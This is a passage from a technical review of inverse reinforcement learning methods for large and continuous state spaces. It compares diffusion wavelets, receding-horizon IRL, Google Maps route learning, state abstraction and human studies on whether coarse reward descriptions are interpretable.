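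Recent methods still recover values first and rewards afterwards. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a diffusion policy, a model that gradually turns random noise into actions like the demonstrator's. Diffusion policies have little in common with diffusion wavelets apart from the name. For a soft-optimal agent, the slope of an action's log-probability with respect to the action is proportional to the slope of Q, so the method fits Q to the diffusion policy's slopes and then estimates V. These slopes determine Q only up to a constant in each state, which a second stage infers. The last stage subtracts the discounted value of the next state from Q to get the reward.

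On four sets of simulated tasks, including a maze and robot manipulation, the method was two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most settings and recovered rewards as well or better. But its final subtraction can magnify errors that vary sharply from one state to the next. Setting the constants in the second stage also requires information besides the agent's choices, because those choices leave one number per state undetermined, by Cao and colleagues' theorem.

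### Turning the policy into a control signal

The fitted policy gives probabilities of moving between sample states, but a robot needs a control u at every moment. Ha and Choi look a short time τ ahead, equal to a few steps of the chain. They calculate y, the expected position of the robot in the state space if it follows the fitted policy for that long. They also use the linear approximation of the dynamics to predict the mean μ(τ) and covariance Σ(τ) without control. The control at time t is then

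u(t) = σ²Gᵀ exp(Aᵀ(τ − t)) Σ(τ)⁻¹ (y − μ(τ)).

Here A is the matrix of derivatives of the drift, as in the construction of the chain. We can check the formula by adding up the effect of u over the whole interval. The terms containing A, G and σ sum to Σ(τ), which cancels Σ(τ)⁻¹ and leaves y − μ(τ). The control therefore moves the mean from where the system would drift to its expected position under the policy. Among all controls that do so in the linear approximation, it has the smallest total of |u|², and hence the lowest control cost.

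For a robot on a line with no drift, the formula reduces to distance divided by time. If the robot is at 0 and its expected position under the policy after 0.1 units of time is 0.2, the control is 2. The robot applies the control for a while and then repeats the calculation from its new state, a scheme called receding-horizon control.

The formula uses only the expected position, which can be a bad place to aim for. If the policy passes an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, the expected position may lie inside the obstacle. A short horizon reduces this risk because the robot can reach only a small region before the next calculation, but too short a horizon makes the control sensitive to the spacing of the samples.

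### The experiment with 25 rooms

Ha and Choi tested the inverse method on the 25-room floor plan described earlier, which gives a chain of 2,500 states. A robot moved in two dimensions and controlled its velocity directly, while random noise disturbed its motion. There was no drift, σ was 1 and h was 0.1.

They gave the algorithm the true frequencies with which the optimal policy visits each state, rather than sampled demonstrations. They then fitted the values at different levels of the wavelet tree and compared them with the exact ones. Using the true frequencies is equivalent to having an infinite record of demonstrations.

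| | Level 3 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the chain in one step at this level | 8 | 256 |
| Time that these steps take | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Scaling functions | 421 | 25 |
| Functions per room, on average | about 17 | 1 |
| Functions per group, on average | about 84 | 5 |
| Result | Value and cost nearly exact | Some error, but preferences between groups remain |

The level 3 result shows that, in this environment, a sixth of the original number of weights is enough to describe the value function well. The inferred cost was also close to the true one, even though inferring it magnifies fine errors. The true value function must therefore contain little of the detail that level 3 discards. A cost that varied sharply inside the rooms would have been a harder test.

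The level 3 functions look roughly like rooms and the level 8 functions like groups, but there are more functions than rooms or groups. Level 3 has about 17 functions for each of the 25 rooms, and level 8 has 25 functions for the five groups. Each level therefore keeps some detail within the regions that its functions appear to cover. This probably helps accuracy at level 3, and it means that the experiment does not show how well one value per room would work.

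The paper reports the root-mean-square value error at each level, but it shows the costs only as pictures. A numerical cost error would be more informative, because the observer wants to know the cost, and a small value error does not guarantee a small cost error.

Two statements in the results conflict with the rest of the paper. The first gives the original number of functions as 3,000, but 25 rooms with 100 samples each make 2,500 states. This hardly affects the conclusion, since the 421 functions of level 3 are 17% of 2,500 and 14% of 3,000. The second is that computing time fell as the number of features rose. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the trade-off between accuracy and computing time described in the same passage. The paper gives no running times that would settle this.

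### What exact frequencies leave out

Given exact frequencies from a chain that fits the model, OptV would recover the right values even with a separate weight for every state, if the answer is unique. The experiment therefore measures only how much accuracy is lost by using coarse functions. In practice, the main reason to use fewer weights is that demonstrations are limited. The experiment has no noisy data, so it can't show whether fewer weights would improve the result in that case.

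There is good reason to expect some improvement. OptV worked poorly with a separate value for every state when Dvijotham and Todorov gave it 12,000 transitions from a pendulum. In the 25 rooms, 12,000 transitions would average about 5 arrivals per state, 29 per level 3 function and 480 per level 8 function. The level 8 weights would be easier to estimate than individual state values, but they would miss whatever the agent cares about on a smaller scale.

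The two-room example suggests that sampling noise would make the value gap between the rooms harder to estimate than the gap between corners a and b, but the cost difference between the rooms easier to infer. The agent changes rooms in only 2% of its steps, so 1,000 transitions contain about 20 crossings, and the typical error in the estimated value gap between the rooms is about 0.23. The agent chooses between a and b much more often, so the error in that gap is about 0.11. An error in the gap between the rooms barely changes over one step, so only 4% of it (with h = 1), or about 0.01, carries over to the cost, while the whole error of 0.11 in the gap between a and b does.

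A test with limited data would also give the observer a way to choose the level. Ha and Choi suggest choosing it by inspecting the features and weighing accuracy against computation. An observer with a long enough record could instead fit the weights at each level on some of the transitions and compare how well they predict the rest. Too fine a level would fit noise and too coarse a level would miss real preferences, so both would predict new transitions less well.

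The experiment also doesn't compare diffusion wavelets with any other method. Bell-shaped functions of position would be a useful comparison because they ignore the walls. Eigenfunctions of the passive dynamics would be another, although 421 of them would probably fit about as well as the level 3 functions, because the matrix for the rooms should be close to symmetric. Any advantage of diffusion wavelets over eigenfunctions would have to appear when the observer adds local detail. The paper reports no test of that stage, or of the control formula in the inverse problem.

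### Planning in the same rooms

The companion paper on the forward problem, *Multiscale Abstraction, Planning and Control using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016), provides some of what is missing here. It tests whether the coarse functions can help a robot plan with a known cost function, but doesn't test whether an observer could use them to infer an unknown one.

The planning paper approximates the desirability z as a weighted sum of scaling functions because the Bellman equation in the forward problem is linear in z. The inverse paper uses the functions to approximate v = −log z instead, because the likelihood is convex in v but not in z. Functions that approximate z well may not approximate v well. Where v rises steadily by 10, z falls by a factor of about 22,000, so a small absolute error in z can be a large error in v. A weighted sum approximating z can also be negative, which leaves v undefined.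 Approximating v by v̂ avoids this because exp(−v̂) is always positive.

The planning experiment used the same 25 rooms with a shorter time step, so rooms and groups appeared at levels 8 and 12, compared with 3 and 8 in the inverse experiment. These levels correspond to physical times of 2.56 and 41 units in the planning experiment and 0.8 and 25.6 in the inverse experiment. If the noise is equally strong in both, random motion covers distances in these times that differ by factors of only 1.8 and 1.3, so the two experiments give reasonably similar scales for the building.

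The planning method also solves the coarse problem first and uses its answer to start the finer ones. In the local stage that follows, according to the 2017 conference version, the planner adds wavelets in the region where the coarse solution's global plan leads. The robot does not need detailed values for rooms off its route. In the inverse problem, the demonstrations would identify the region instead. The success of the local stage in planning makes it plausible that wavelets can also refine an inferred value function, but the planner is given the cost throughout the region, while an observer has to estimate every additional weight from data.

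In the second planning experiment, the quadrotor took detours when it relied on the level 4 functions. One would expect detours from a value function that is accurate for distant regions but imprecise nearby, because the control depends on how v differs between states within reach. An observer who fitted a demonstrator's values at this level could therefore predict detours that the demonstrator would not take.

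### From the 2016 paper to the 2021 article

Ha's doctoral thesis at KAIST, *Multiscale methods for high-dimensional optimal control and planning in robotics* (2018), presents one framework for solving the forward and inverse problems, both from the coarsest approximation to the finest. For systems with 50 or more dimensions, such as a humanoid robot, the thesis uses a latent variable model instead of diffusion wavelets. The model learns a low-dimensional description of the motion. Diffusion wavelets need samples that cover the space, and no realistic number could cover 50 dimensions evenly.

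Ha, Chae and Choi (2021) published the journal version of the inverse method in *A diffusion wavelets-based multiscale framework for inverse optimal control of stochastic systems*. As in the 2016 paper, the observer solves an inverse problem on abstract states, working from coarse to fine, and uses the result to compute a continuous control over a short horizon. Ha and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that follows paths through a complex environment and a quadrotor that catches a ball.

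The ball-catching task extends the method from the 2016 robot, which could set its velocity directly, to a quadrotor, which has momentum. Noise and control affect the quadrotor's position only through its velocity. As with the pendulum, this means that behaviour over very short steps cannot fully determine the state cost. Catching the ball can show that the inferred values lead to useful control, but it is weaker evidence that the inferred cost is the demonstrator's own, since several different costs could produce the same catch.

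## Other ways to handle large and continuous state spaces

Diffusion wavelets need samples that cover the whole state space, which restricts them to systems that have few state variables or that split into independent parts. Other methods ignore most of the space, assume the dynamics are smooth, divide each demonstration into stages, or group states in which the expert behaves similarly.

### Planning only near the demonstrations

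Maximum-entropy IRL compares a demonstration with every possible alternative, because the normalising constant Z adds them all up. Levine and Koltun compare it only with small variations of itself. Let u be the list of actions in the demonstration and r(u) the total reward they earn. Around u, Levine and Koltun replace r with a quadratic approximation that has gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H. The sum over alternatives then has a formula, and the log-likelihood of the demonstration becomes

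½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action variables and |−H| is a determinant. The first term is never positive near a peak, and it is zero when no small change to the actions would alter the reward. The second term grows as the reward falls away more steeply on every side. The fit therefore favours rewards that put the demonstration close to a sharp peak.

For example, suppose a driver chooses only a speed u, and the reward is −½k(u − m)². Then g is −k(u − m), H is −k, and the formula gives the log-density of a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/k. If the recorded speeds cluster tightly around 100, the observer infers that the driver prefers a speed near 100 and that the penalty for departing from it is heavy.

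Levine and Koltun's method only requires demonstrations to be locally optimal. A driver may take every corner perfectly and still follow a longer route than necessary, and most IRL methods would have to explain the longer route as a preference. Levine and Koltun's method ignores the choice of route, so it also learns nothing from a route that the driver chose deliberately.

The method needs no grid, and with linearised dynamics its running time grows linearly with the length of the demonstration. In tests on a simulated robot arm, adding joints hardly affected the quality of the inferred reward, while maximum-entropy IRL on a grid became intractable with more than two joints. However, the method assumes noiseless dynamics, a fixed task length and differentiable features.

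Levine and Koltun also learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations in a continuous simulator. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human. The learned tailgater was less accurate, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3. The drivers' real rewards were unknown, so these figures measure how closely the learned driving matched the human driving.

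Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also plan locally but allow for noise in the controls. Their assumptions are close to those of linearly solvable control, so the best distribution of control sequences over the next K steps is again the uncontrolled one, with each sequence weighted by exp(−S/λ), where S is its total state cost and λ sets the weight of the control cost. A program can therefore sample random sequences in a simulator and weight them, without computing a value function. At each time step, the algorithm

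1. samples many control sequences of K steps from the current state and weights them
2. adjusts the cost function, a small neural network, to lower the cost of the expert's next K steps and raise the cost of the weighted samples
3. applies the first control and repeats the process from the new state.

The observer needs a record of the expert's states but not of the controls. The simulator must be able to restart from any state the algorithm reaches.

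Xu and colleagues prove that errors grow at most linearly with the length of the task, T. When a learner simply copies actions, its error can grow with T². Suppose that at every step the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the model's distributions over the next K steps is below ε. Over T steps, the total variation distance between their distributions of visited states is then below T√(ε/2). This distance is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event, so it can't exceed 1. The guarantee is weak for long tasks, since keeping the distance below 0.1 when T = 1,000 requires an ε below 0.00000002. The theorem also doesn't bound the error in the cost.

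Xu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. For five of them, the table compares it with f-IRL, a strong earlier method that matches the distribution of visited states. Each number is the learned policy's reward as a share of the expert's.

| Task | State variables | Xu and colleagues, no noise | f-IRL, no noise | Xu and colleagues, high noise | f-IRL, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
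| LunarLander | 8 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| CarRacing | 96 × 96 image | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

On the sixth task, a pendulum, the two methods nearly tied without noise. Most of the advantage appears when the controls are noisy, because the model accounts for that noise explicitly. In CarRacing, the learned policy took corners correctly but drove too slowly.

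A further test used costs learned without noise to plan under high noise. On Walker2d, the resulting policy earned 69% of the noise-free expert's reward, compared with 22% for f-IRL. The expert trained for that noise level earned only 72%, so the cost transferred well. It transferred less well on Hopper, where the method's policy earned 67% and the expert trained for high noise earned 90%.

On Hopper, raising K from 5 to 20 increased the score from 1,100 to 3,072. Raising K to 100 increased the score only to 3,083 and took about ten times as much simulation.

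A short horizon can also distort the inferred cost. A planner that optimises over 5 steps doesn't account for a goal 50 steps away. To explain an agent that heads for that goal, the fit has to assign each state along the way a lower cost than the last. The inferred cost then contains part of the value function, and it becomes misleading if someone blocks the route. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that local optimisation may make the learned cost depend on the optimiser.

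### Routes in Google Maps

The Google Maps model also uses a horizon, but its planner accounts for everything up to the destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road network of 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Three approximations made the problem manageable.

Researchers divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. Each model did worse outside its own region, which suggests that preferences differ from place to place.

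Second, they merged any segment with only one exit into the next segment. This and a change to how they stored large junctions reduced one test network from about 124,000 nodes to 85,000 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy. Drivers have no choice to make on a segment with one exit, so merging it discards no evidence of their preferences. The merging is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

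Third, the planner models the driver as soft-optimal for the next H turns and as following the single best route after that. With H = 0 the method reduces to maximum margin planning, and with unlimited H it becomes maximum-entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Finding the best remaining route takes little computation, so the method can plan all the way to the destination, and the inferred reward doesn't have to compensate for a short planning horizon.

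The model predicted the exact route for 49.6% of car trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, a relative gain of about 16%. The baseline used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The often-quoted 24% gain is for two-wheelers in test cities, because worldwide two-wheeler data did not exist.

In nine test cities, the baseline predicted 42.7% of car routes exactly, and IRL with a weighted sum of features predicted 45.5%. A neural network raised this to 46.3%, and adding a separate reward for every road segment raised it to 50.3%. Maximum-entropy IRL with the same detailed reward reached 50.1%, so the choice of planner mattered much less than the detail in the reward.

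Some of that detail corrects errors in the map rather than describing what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improves the directions, but it does not mean that drivers value passing through the gate.

### Expanding in fixed functions

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, keep the whole state space but describe it with standard functions such as sines and cosines. The state is a number between −1 and 1, and there are finitely many actions. The observer knows the expert's policy exactly but not the dynamics. The method writes the transition density for action a as

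P_a(s'|s) = Σ φ_i(s') Z_ij φ_j(s)

where the φ's are orthonormal, meaning that the integral of φ_i² is 1 and that of φ_iφ_j is 0 for different i and j. This property makes the coefficients easy to estimate. The observer picks states s at random, samples a next state s' from each, and averages 2φ_i(s')φ_j(s). The average converges to Z_ij.

The reward is also a weighted sum of these functions, with weights α. Ng and Russell's condition for the policy to be optimal then becomes αᵀF_a φ(s) > 0 for every state s and rejected action a, where F_a is a matrix computed from the Z's and the discount factor. No program can check infinitely many states, so the method requires the left-hand side to be at least 1 at points a distance c apart and relies on its smoothness between them. A linear programme then finds the weights with the smallest total absolute value that satisfy these constraints.

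Dexter and colleagues prove that the result is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of samples that grows roughly as k² log(k/δ), where k is the number of functions. The proof requires that

- some reward with weights of total absolute value 1 satisfies the optimality condition by a margin β in every state
- the left-hand side changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, with cρ smaller than β
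- k functions describe the dynamics accurately enough
- the largest sum of absolute values in any row of Z, bounded by Δ, is below 1/(2γ).

If the basis contains a function that is constant over the states, the last condition limits the theorem to discount factors below 0.5. Such a function has the same expected value after any transition, which forces Δ to be at least 1. The method can still work where the proof does not apply. In one of Dexter and colleagues' tests, with γ = 0.7 and Δ = 1.45, the failure rate fell with more data as they had predicted.

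Even when its conditions hold, the theorem can require very many samples. With γ = 0.3, Δ = 1, β − cρ = 0.03, five functions and three actions, it requires about 70 billion sampled transitions per action for 95% confidence.

"Correct" here means that the expert's policy is optimal under the reward, so the guarantee does not reduce the ambiguity among rewards that fit. The choice of functions also matters, because the version of the theorem for sines and cosines requires transition densities with bounded higher derivatives, which a wall would violate. Diffusion wavelets adapt to walls because they are built from the system's own motion. The number of functions and samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables unless the dynamics split into independent parts, a condition Ha and Choi also relied on for the quadrotor.

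Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study systems whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. They prove that when the observer has to learn the expert's policy from samples, estimating the full feasible set of rewards still takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states. This dependence disappears if the observer already knows the policy.

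One proposed method for an unknown expert policy tests one candidate reward at a time. It measures how much worse the expert's policy is than the best policy under the candidate, and accepts the candidate if the gap is below a chosen threshold. For example, suppose an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and soup at −1, so the expert eats the muffin. A candidate that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has a gap of only 0.01, although the feasible set excludes it. A candidate that values the muffin and the cake at −1 and the soup at 1 has a gap of 2.

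The number of demonstrations that their algorithm, CATY-IRL, needs to estimate these gaps depends on d and the length of the task, but not on the number of states. The algorithm doesn't generate candidate rewards, and a candidate with a small gap can still misvalue the options the expert rejected. For example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a gap of 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments.

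### Dividing a demonstration into stages

Suppose a courier drives east to a depot, collects a parcel and drives back west to a customer. The courier passes the same corner in both directions, so no reward that depends only on position explains both trips well. Two simple rewards used in sequence would explain them, the first for reaching the depot and the second for reaching the customer. Making the regions finer or coarser would not help.

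In 2012, Michini and How introduced Bayesian nonparametric IRL, which finds such subgoals without fixing their number in advance. It assigns each recorded step, a state and an action, to a subgoal and assumes that the agent usually chooses good actions for reaching it. The prior favours subgoals that already have many steps assigned to them. If one subgoal has 8 steps, another has 2 and the parameter for new subgoals is 1, the next step has a prior probability of 8/11 of belonging to the first, 2/11 of belonging to the second and 1/11 of starting a new one. The method combines these probabilities with how likely the recorded action is under each subgoal. Michini, Cutler and How later reduced the computation with real-time dynamic programming, which updates values only in states that simulated runs reach.

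This prior ignores the order of the steps, but Krishnan and colleagues' sequential windowed IRL uses it. The method scans short windows of consecutive states for points where the motion changes in a similar way across demonstrations, and divides the task there. Each segment gets its own local reward, such as one for approaching the place where the segment ends. The learner also tracks which segments it has completed, since the best action at the courier's corner depends on whether the parcel is in the van.

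Dividing a task into time segments simplifies each reward but enlarges the state, which must also record the current segment. With five segments, a grid of 10,000 states becomes one of 50,000, although each segment may need only part of the original grid. Coarsening the states leaves fewer values to fit, but a single reward must still cover the whole task. The levels of a diffusion wavelet tree also correspond to increasingly long times, but these describe how far the uncontrolled system wanders, not stages in the agent's plan.

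Stages also add ambiguity, because an observer who allows a new subgoal at every step can explain any trajectory by making each next state a goal. The inferred number of stages therefore depends on the prior or the segmentation rule as well as on the behaviour, much as it does in Shehab and colleagues' search for the reward that changes the fewest times.

### Grouping states by the expert's choices

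Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, develops a method that he and his colleagues published in 2019, which groups states according to what an expert does in them. The aim is to minimise the number of groups plus β times the value lost by following one policy per group, where β sets how much performance matters. This is hard to optimise directly, so the algorithm minimises

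H(groups) + β × average divergence of the group's policy from the expert's

where H is the entropy of the groups, weighted by how often the expert visits them. The algorithm, called DIBS, starts with random groups. It moves each state to the group with the best balance between being large and having a policy like the expert's in that state. It then averages the expert's policy within each group and repeats until little changes. The result is a local optimum, so a different start can give different groups.

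For example, suppose an expert visits three junctions equally often and turns left at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. When β is below about 2.2, the best solution puts all three junctions in one group. Between about 2.2 and about 70, it groups the first two and keeps the third separate. Above about 70, it gives each junction its own group.

Abel presents the new objective as an upper bound on the original one, but the proof fails when small errors have lasting effects. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.99 stays on a ledge and earns 1 per step. The group's policy steps off with probability 0.01 at each step, which ends all rewards. The divergence is only 0.01, so Abel's lemma limits the loss to 14% of the largest possible value, but the actual loss is about 50%.

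The experiments are better evidence that the method works. In a grid of four connected rooms, the expert followed the best policy but acted randomly 5% of the time. Two groups were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's. With β = 1, the algorithm found four groups that roughly matched the directions in which the expert moved. These groups also helped a program that learned the task by trial and error. It learned fastest with β = 1 when it had 100 attempts, but with 1,000 attempts a program without groups did better.

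DIBS and diffusion wavelets can produce very different groups of states. DIBS may put opposite corners of a building in one group because the expert walks north in both. Diffusion wavelets keep them apart because an uncontrolled robot takes a long time to get from one to the other. DIBS can also separate two neighbouring spots where the expert turns in different directions, even if random motion quickly carries the robot between them.

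Neither method necessarily preserves differences in cost. In the earlier two-room example, scaling functions merge the hot-stove and armchair states. The agent's next move has the same probabilities from both, so DIBS does not need to separate them either. The agent's dislike of the stove shows only in how rarely it enters that state. DIBS returns groups of states and a policy, but no reward. An observer would still have to infer the reward, and using these groups as its features could hide the stove's cost.

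*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses similar mathematics but no demonstrator. Its method groups states and actions that have similar rewards and lead to similar next states, so it needs the reward that IRL is trying to find. The paper bounds the error in the values by the sum of a learning error, which further computation can reduce, and an abstraction error, which comes from the grouping. To choose the level of detail, the method starts with coarse groups and refines them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

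In three small tasks, the program reached the best performance while keeping 32%, 16% and 13% of the original state–action detail. Grouping only exactly equivalent state–action pairs kept 95%, 33% and 20%. Ha and Choi chose the level by inspection. A similar rule could replace that step, but an observer would need an estimate of the unknown cost to calculate the abstraction error.

### The methods compared

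| Method | What it simplifies | What the observer must have | What it returns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion wavelets (Ha and Choi) | The value function | Passive dynamics and the control cost | A value function and a state cost | Best fit at each level, but no bound on the cost error |
| Local approximation (Levine and Koltun) | Alternatives to the demonstration | Noiseless dynamics and reward features | A reward | None for the reward |
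| Receding horizon (Xu and colleagues) | Planning beyond K steps | A simulator that can restart anywhere | A state cost | Error in visited states grows at most linearly with task length |
| Google Maps | The road network and distant choices | The road map and each trip's destination | A reward for each road segment | None, but a measured gain of 16% for cars |
| Fixed functions (Dexter and colleagues) | Dynamics and reward | The expert's exact policy and sampled transitions | A reward | The policy is optimal under the reward, with high probability, for γ below 0.5 |
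| Reward testing (Lazzati and colleagues) | The question, to one candidate at a time | Linear features and access to the environment | Acceptance or rejection | Accurate gaps from data that do not grow with the number of states |
| Subgoals (Michini and How) | The reward within each stage | Dynamics and a prior over subgoals | Several simple rewards | None that the stages are the agent's own |
| Compression (Abel) | States with similar expert choices | The expert's policy and visit frequencies | Groups and a policy | A local optimum of the compression objective |

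## Whether coarse descriptions make the result easier to understand

Grouping states into regions makes the inverse problem smaller, and it might also make the answer easier to understand. Ha and Choi claim this benefit for the features, the demonstrated trajectories and the resulting policy. They call the features "naturally interpretable" because each one is localised, and they expect a user to choose the level, and later the extra wavelets, by looking at them.

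Ha and Choi's evidence is a set of pictures. They show the scaling functions, which roughly resemble rooms or groups of rooms, and the exact and approximate values and costs. In the example, Ha and Choi don't write any trajectory or policy in terms of abstract states, and they report no test with users. The abstract of the 2021 article by Ha and colleagues doesn't mention interpretability.

### One path written as rooms

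An example shows what a reader could gain. Label the five groups in the floor plan A to E, and number the rooms in each group from 1 to 5. Suppose a robot takes 200 steps to get from one room to another. The raw record is a list of 200 sample states, each one of 2,500 possibilities. As a list of rooms, the same trip might be

A4 → A1 → A2 → B3 → B1 → B5

and as a list of groups it is just A → B. A person can remember the list of rooms, compare it with other trips and notice, for instance, that the robot always passes through B1. The list leaves out how long the robot spent in each room and where in the room it went.

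Diffusion wavelets don't produce this list by themselves. Level 3 has about 17 scaling functions per room, and several of them can be non-zero at the same sample. Someone has to decide which functions belong to A4 before a program can print that label. A person with a floor plan can do this easily, but could also use the plan to label the samples directly, without wavelets.

### Readable, faithful and predictive descriptions

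A description can be "interpretable" in at least three senses. It is *readable* if a person can take it in and say what its parts refer to, *faithful* if it matches what the agent does, and *predictive* if it helps a person work out what the agent will do in a new case.

A description can have one of these properties without the others. "The robot likes corners" is readable but may be false. A table of 2,500 exact values is faithful, but few people could learn anything from it. The list of rooms may match every recorded trip and still not help anyone predict the robot's route after someone locks B1, because it doesn't explain why the robot chose its earlier routes.

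The pictures of rooms are evidence only of readability, while the value and cost maps are evidence of faithfulness, at least when the data are unlimited. Ha and Choi's experiment doesn't test whether a person can use the pictures or the maps to predict anything.

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formal standard of faithfulness for policies built from human concepts, such as "near an obstacle". Each concept groups states, and the action values of states in the same group must differ by at most ε under the optimal policy. In the earlier two-room example, the scaling functions of level 1 merge state a, with the hot stove, and state b, with the armchair. Every action has an expected cost 1.39 higher from a than from b, so this grouping meets the standard only if ε is at least 1.39.

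### Tests with human participants

Researchers have tested other kinds of grouping on people. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed participants coarse maps of a known reward. To make the maps, they chose groups Z of states X that maximise

I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

where Y is the reward and I measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. I(X;Z) is the *complexity* of the map, and a larger β gives fewer groups. They also measured each map's *distortion*, the mean squared error that remains when someone predicts the reward from the group alone. To vary distortion separately from complexity, they made some maps with groups that ignored the reward, such as vertical strips.

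In the first experiment, the reward depended on position in a five-by-five grid. Sanneman and colleagues analysed answers from 45 of the 51 participants. Each person saw one map of a smoothly varying reward and one map of a random reward, with between one and eight regions. They then ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the best path they could between two squares, and rated their mental workload. The second experiment attached rewards to colours and had 47 participants, 45 of whom gave usable answers. Participants saw a grouped colour chart and then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. The table gives the rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

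| Reward | Correct ranking and distortion | Quality of path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two rewards in each experiment, workload increased significantly with complexity in both experiments. People understood less when a map misrepresented the reward, and they worked harder when it contained more detail. Part of the loss of understanding is automatic, because nobody can rank two squares correctly if the map gives them the same colour. The colour experiment is closer to a test of prediction in a new case, since participants had to apply what they learned from the chart to a different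 grid. In that experiment, a more accurate map did not reliably lead to better paths. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the extra step and to lucky guesses by people with uninformative maps.

The maps with the lowest distortion came from the true reward, which an IRL observer doesn't have. Diffusion wavelets group states by how the uncontrolled system moves, so their regions may fit the reward no better than the vertical strips did. Similarly, grouping states by room works well only if the agent's costs happen to be similar within each room. In the two-room example, the state costs of a, b, c and d are 0.92, −0.47, 0 and 0, up to a constant. One group per room has a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.24. Putting the stove in one group and everything else in another has a complexity of 0.81 bits and a distortion of 0.04, but the observer would need to know the costs to choose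 this simpler and more accurate map.

An earlier paper by Sanneman and Shah, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared many ways of explaining a reward to people. Grouping features helped people understand the reward better than every other approach except stating it directly. It also reduced their workload when the reward was complex. This is good evidence for abstraction in general, although the groups were made by hand and the researchers knew the reward.

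Results for summaries of behaviour are less encouraging. In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) clustered the frames of Atari games by appearance and time, and used one typical frame from each cluster as a snapshot. Nine people from computer science, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, watched an animation and picked the matching recording out of six, shown either as snapshots or in full. Accuracy, confidence and perceived difficulty did not differ significantly between the two formats. Most participants found the snapshots useful, but one said that the missing frames required "a mental leap".

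With nine people, the study could easily have missed a large difference. Even if all nine had been right about a game with one display and only five with the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Matching a recording also doesn't require predicting what the agent would do in a new situation.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two kinds of summary in a study of 20 people, each of whom used both. The baseline was a graph of abstract states that showed the agents' most likely task sequences side by side. The other was a new summary designed to show how the agents' tasks fit together. Participants answered questions about coordination more accurately with the new summary, which suggests that a graph can be readable and still omit information the reader needs.

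*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) has the most direct test of prediction. It asked 147 people to study examples of an agent's choices and then predict its actions in states outside those examples. Some summaries were designed for readers who infer the agent's reward and plan from it, and others for readers who imitate the agent's choices. In computer simulations, predictions were more accurate when the summary matched the simulated reader's method. How well a description helps someone predict therefore depends on how that person reasons, which a picture of the features doesn't show. A similar test of Ha and Choi's method could show people a coarse cost map, close a door and ask them where the robot will go.

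### What simpler policies lose

A robot that acts on a simplified description may also perform worse. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, measured this on seven simulated control tasks. Each policy is a short list of prototype states, with one action for each. The robot blends these actions, giving more weight to the prototypes closest to its current state, and falls back on a default action when no prototype is close.

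They compared these policies with neural networks trained by two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and averaged the results over 25 runs. With the largest number of prototypes, 20 or 40 depending on the task, their method beat PPO on five of the seven tasks and TRPO on two. At the smaller sizes, which they found much easier to inspect, it lost to both on all seven, though sometimes only by a modest margin. A simulated robot called Ant, with 28 state variables, learned to walk with ten prototypes and 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 parameters for the neural network. Another robot, Walker2D, did not learn to walk even with 40 prototypes.

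A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to hop with ten prototypes, but its movement relied on only three: one for pushing off, one for turning the ankle and one for landing. When Akrour and colleagues allowed only about three from the start, the robot at best learned not to fall over. A policy can therefore have a short description even if a program can't learn it in that form. This helps with inverse problems, where the demonstrator already has a policy and the observer only has to describe it. A coarse description then doesn't affect the demonstrator's performance, but a robot that uses the description for control may perform worse, as Ha and Choi's quadrotor did when it took detours.

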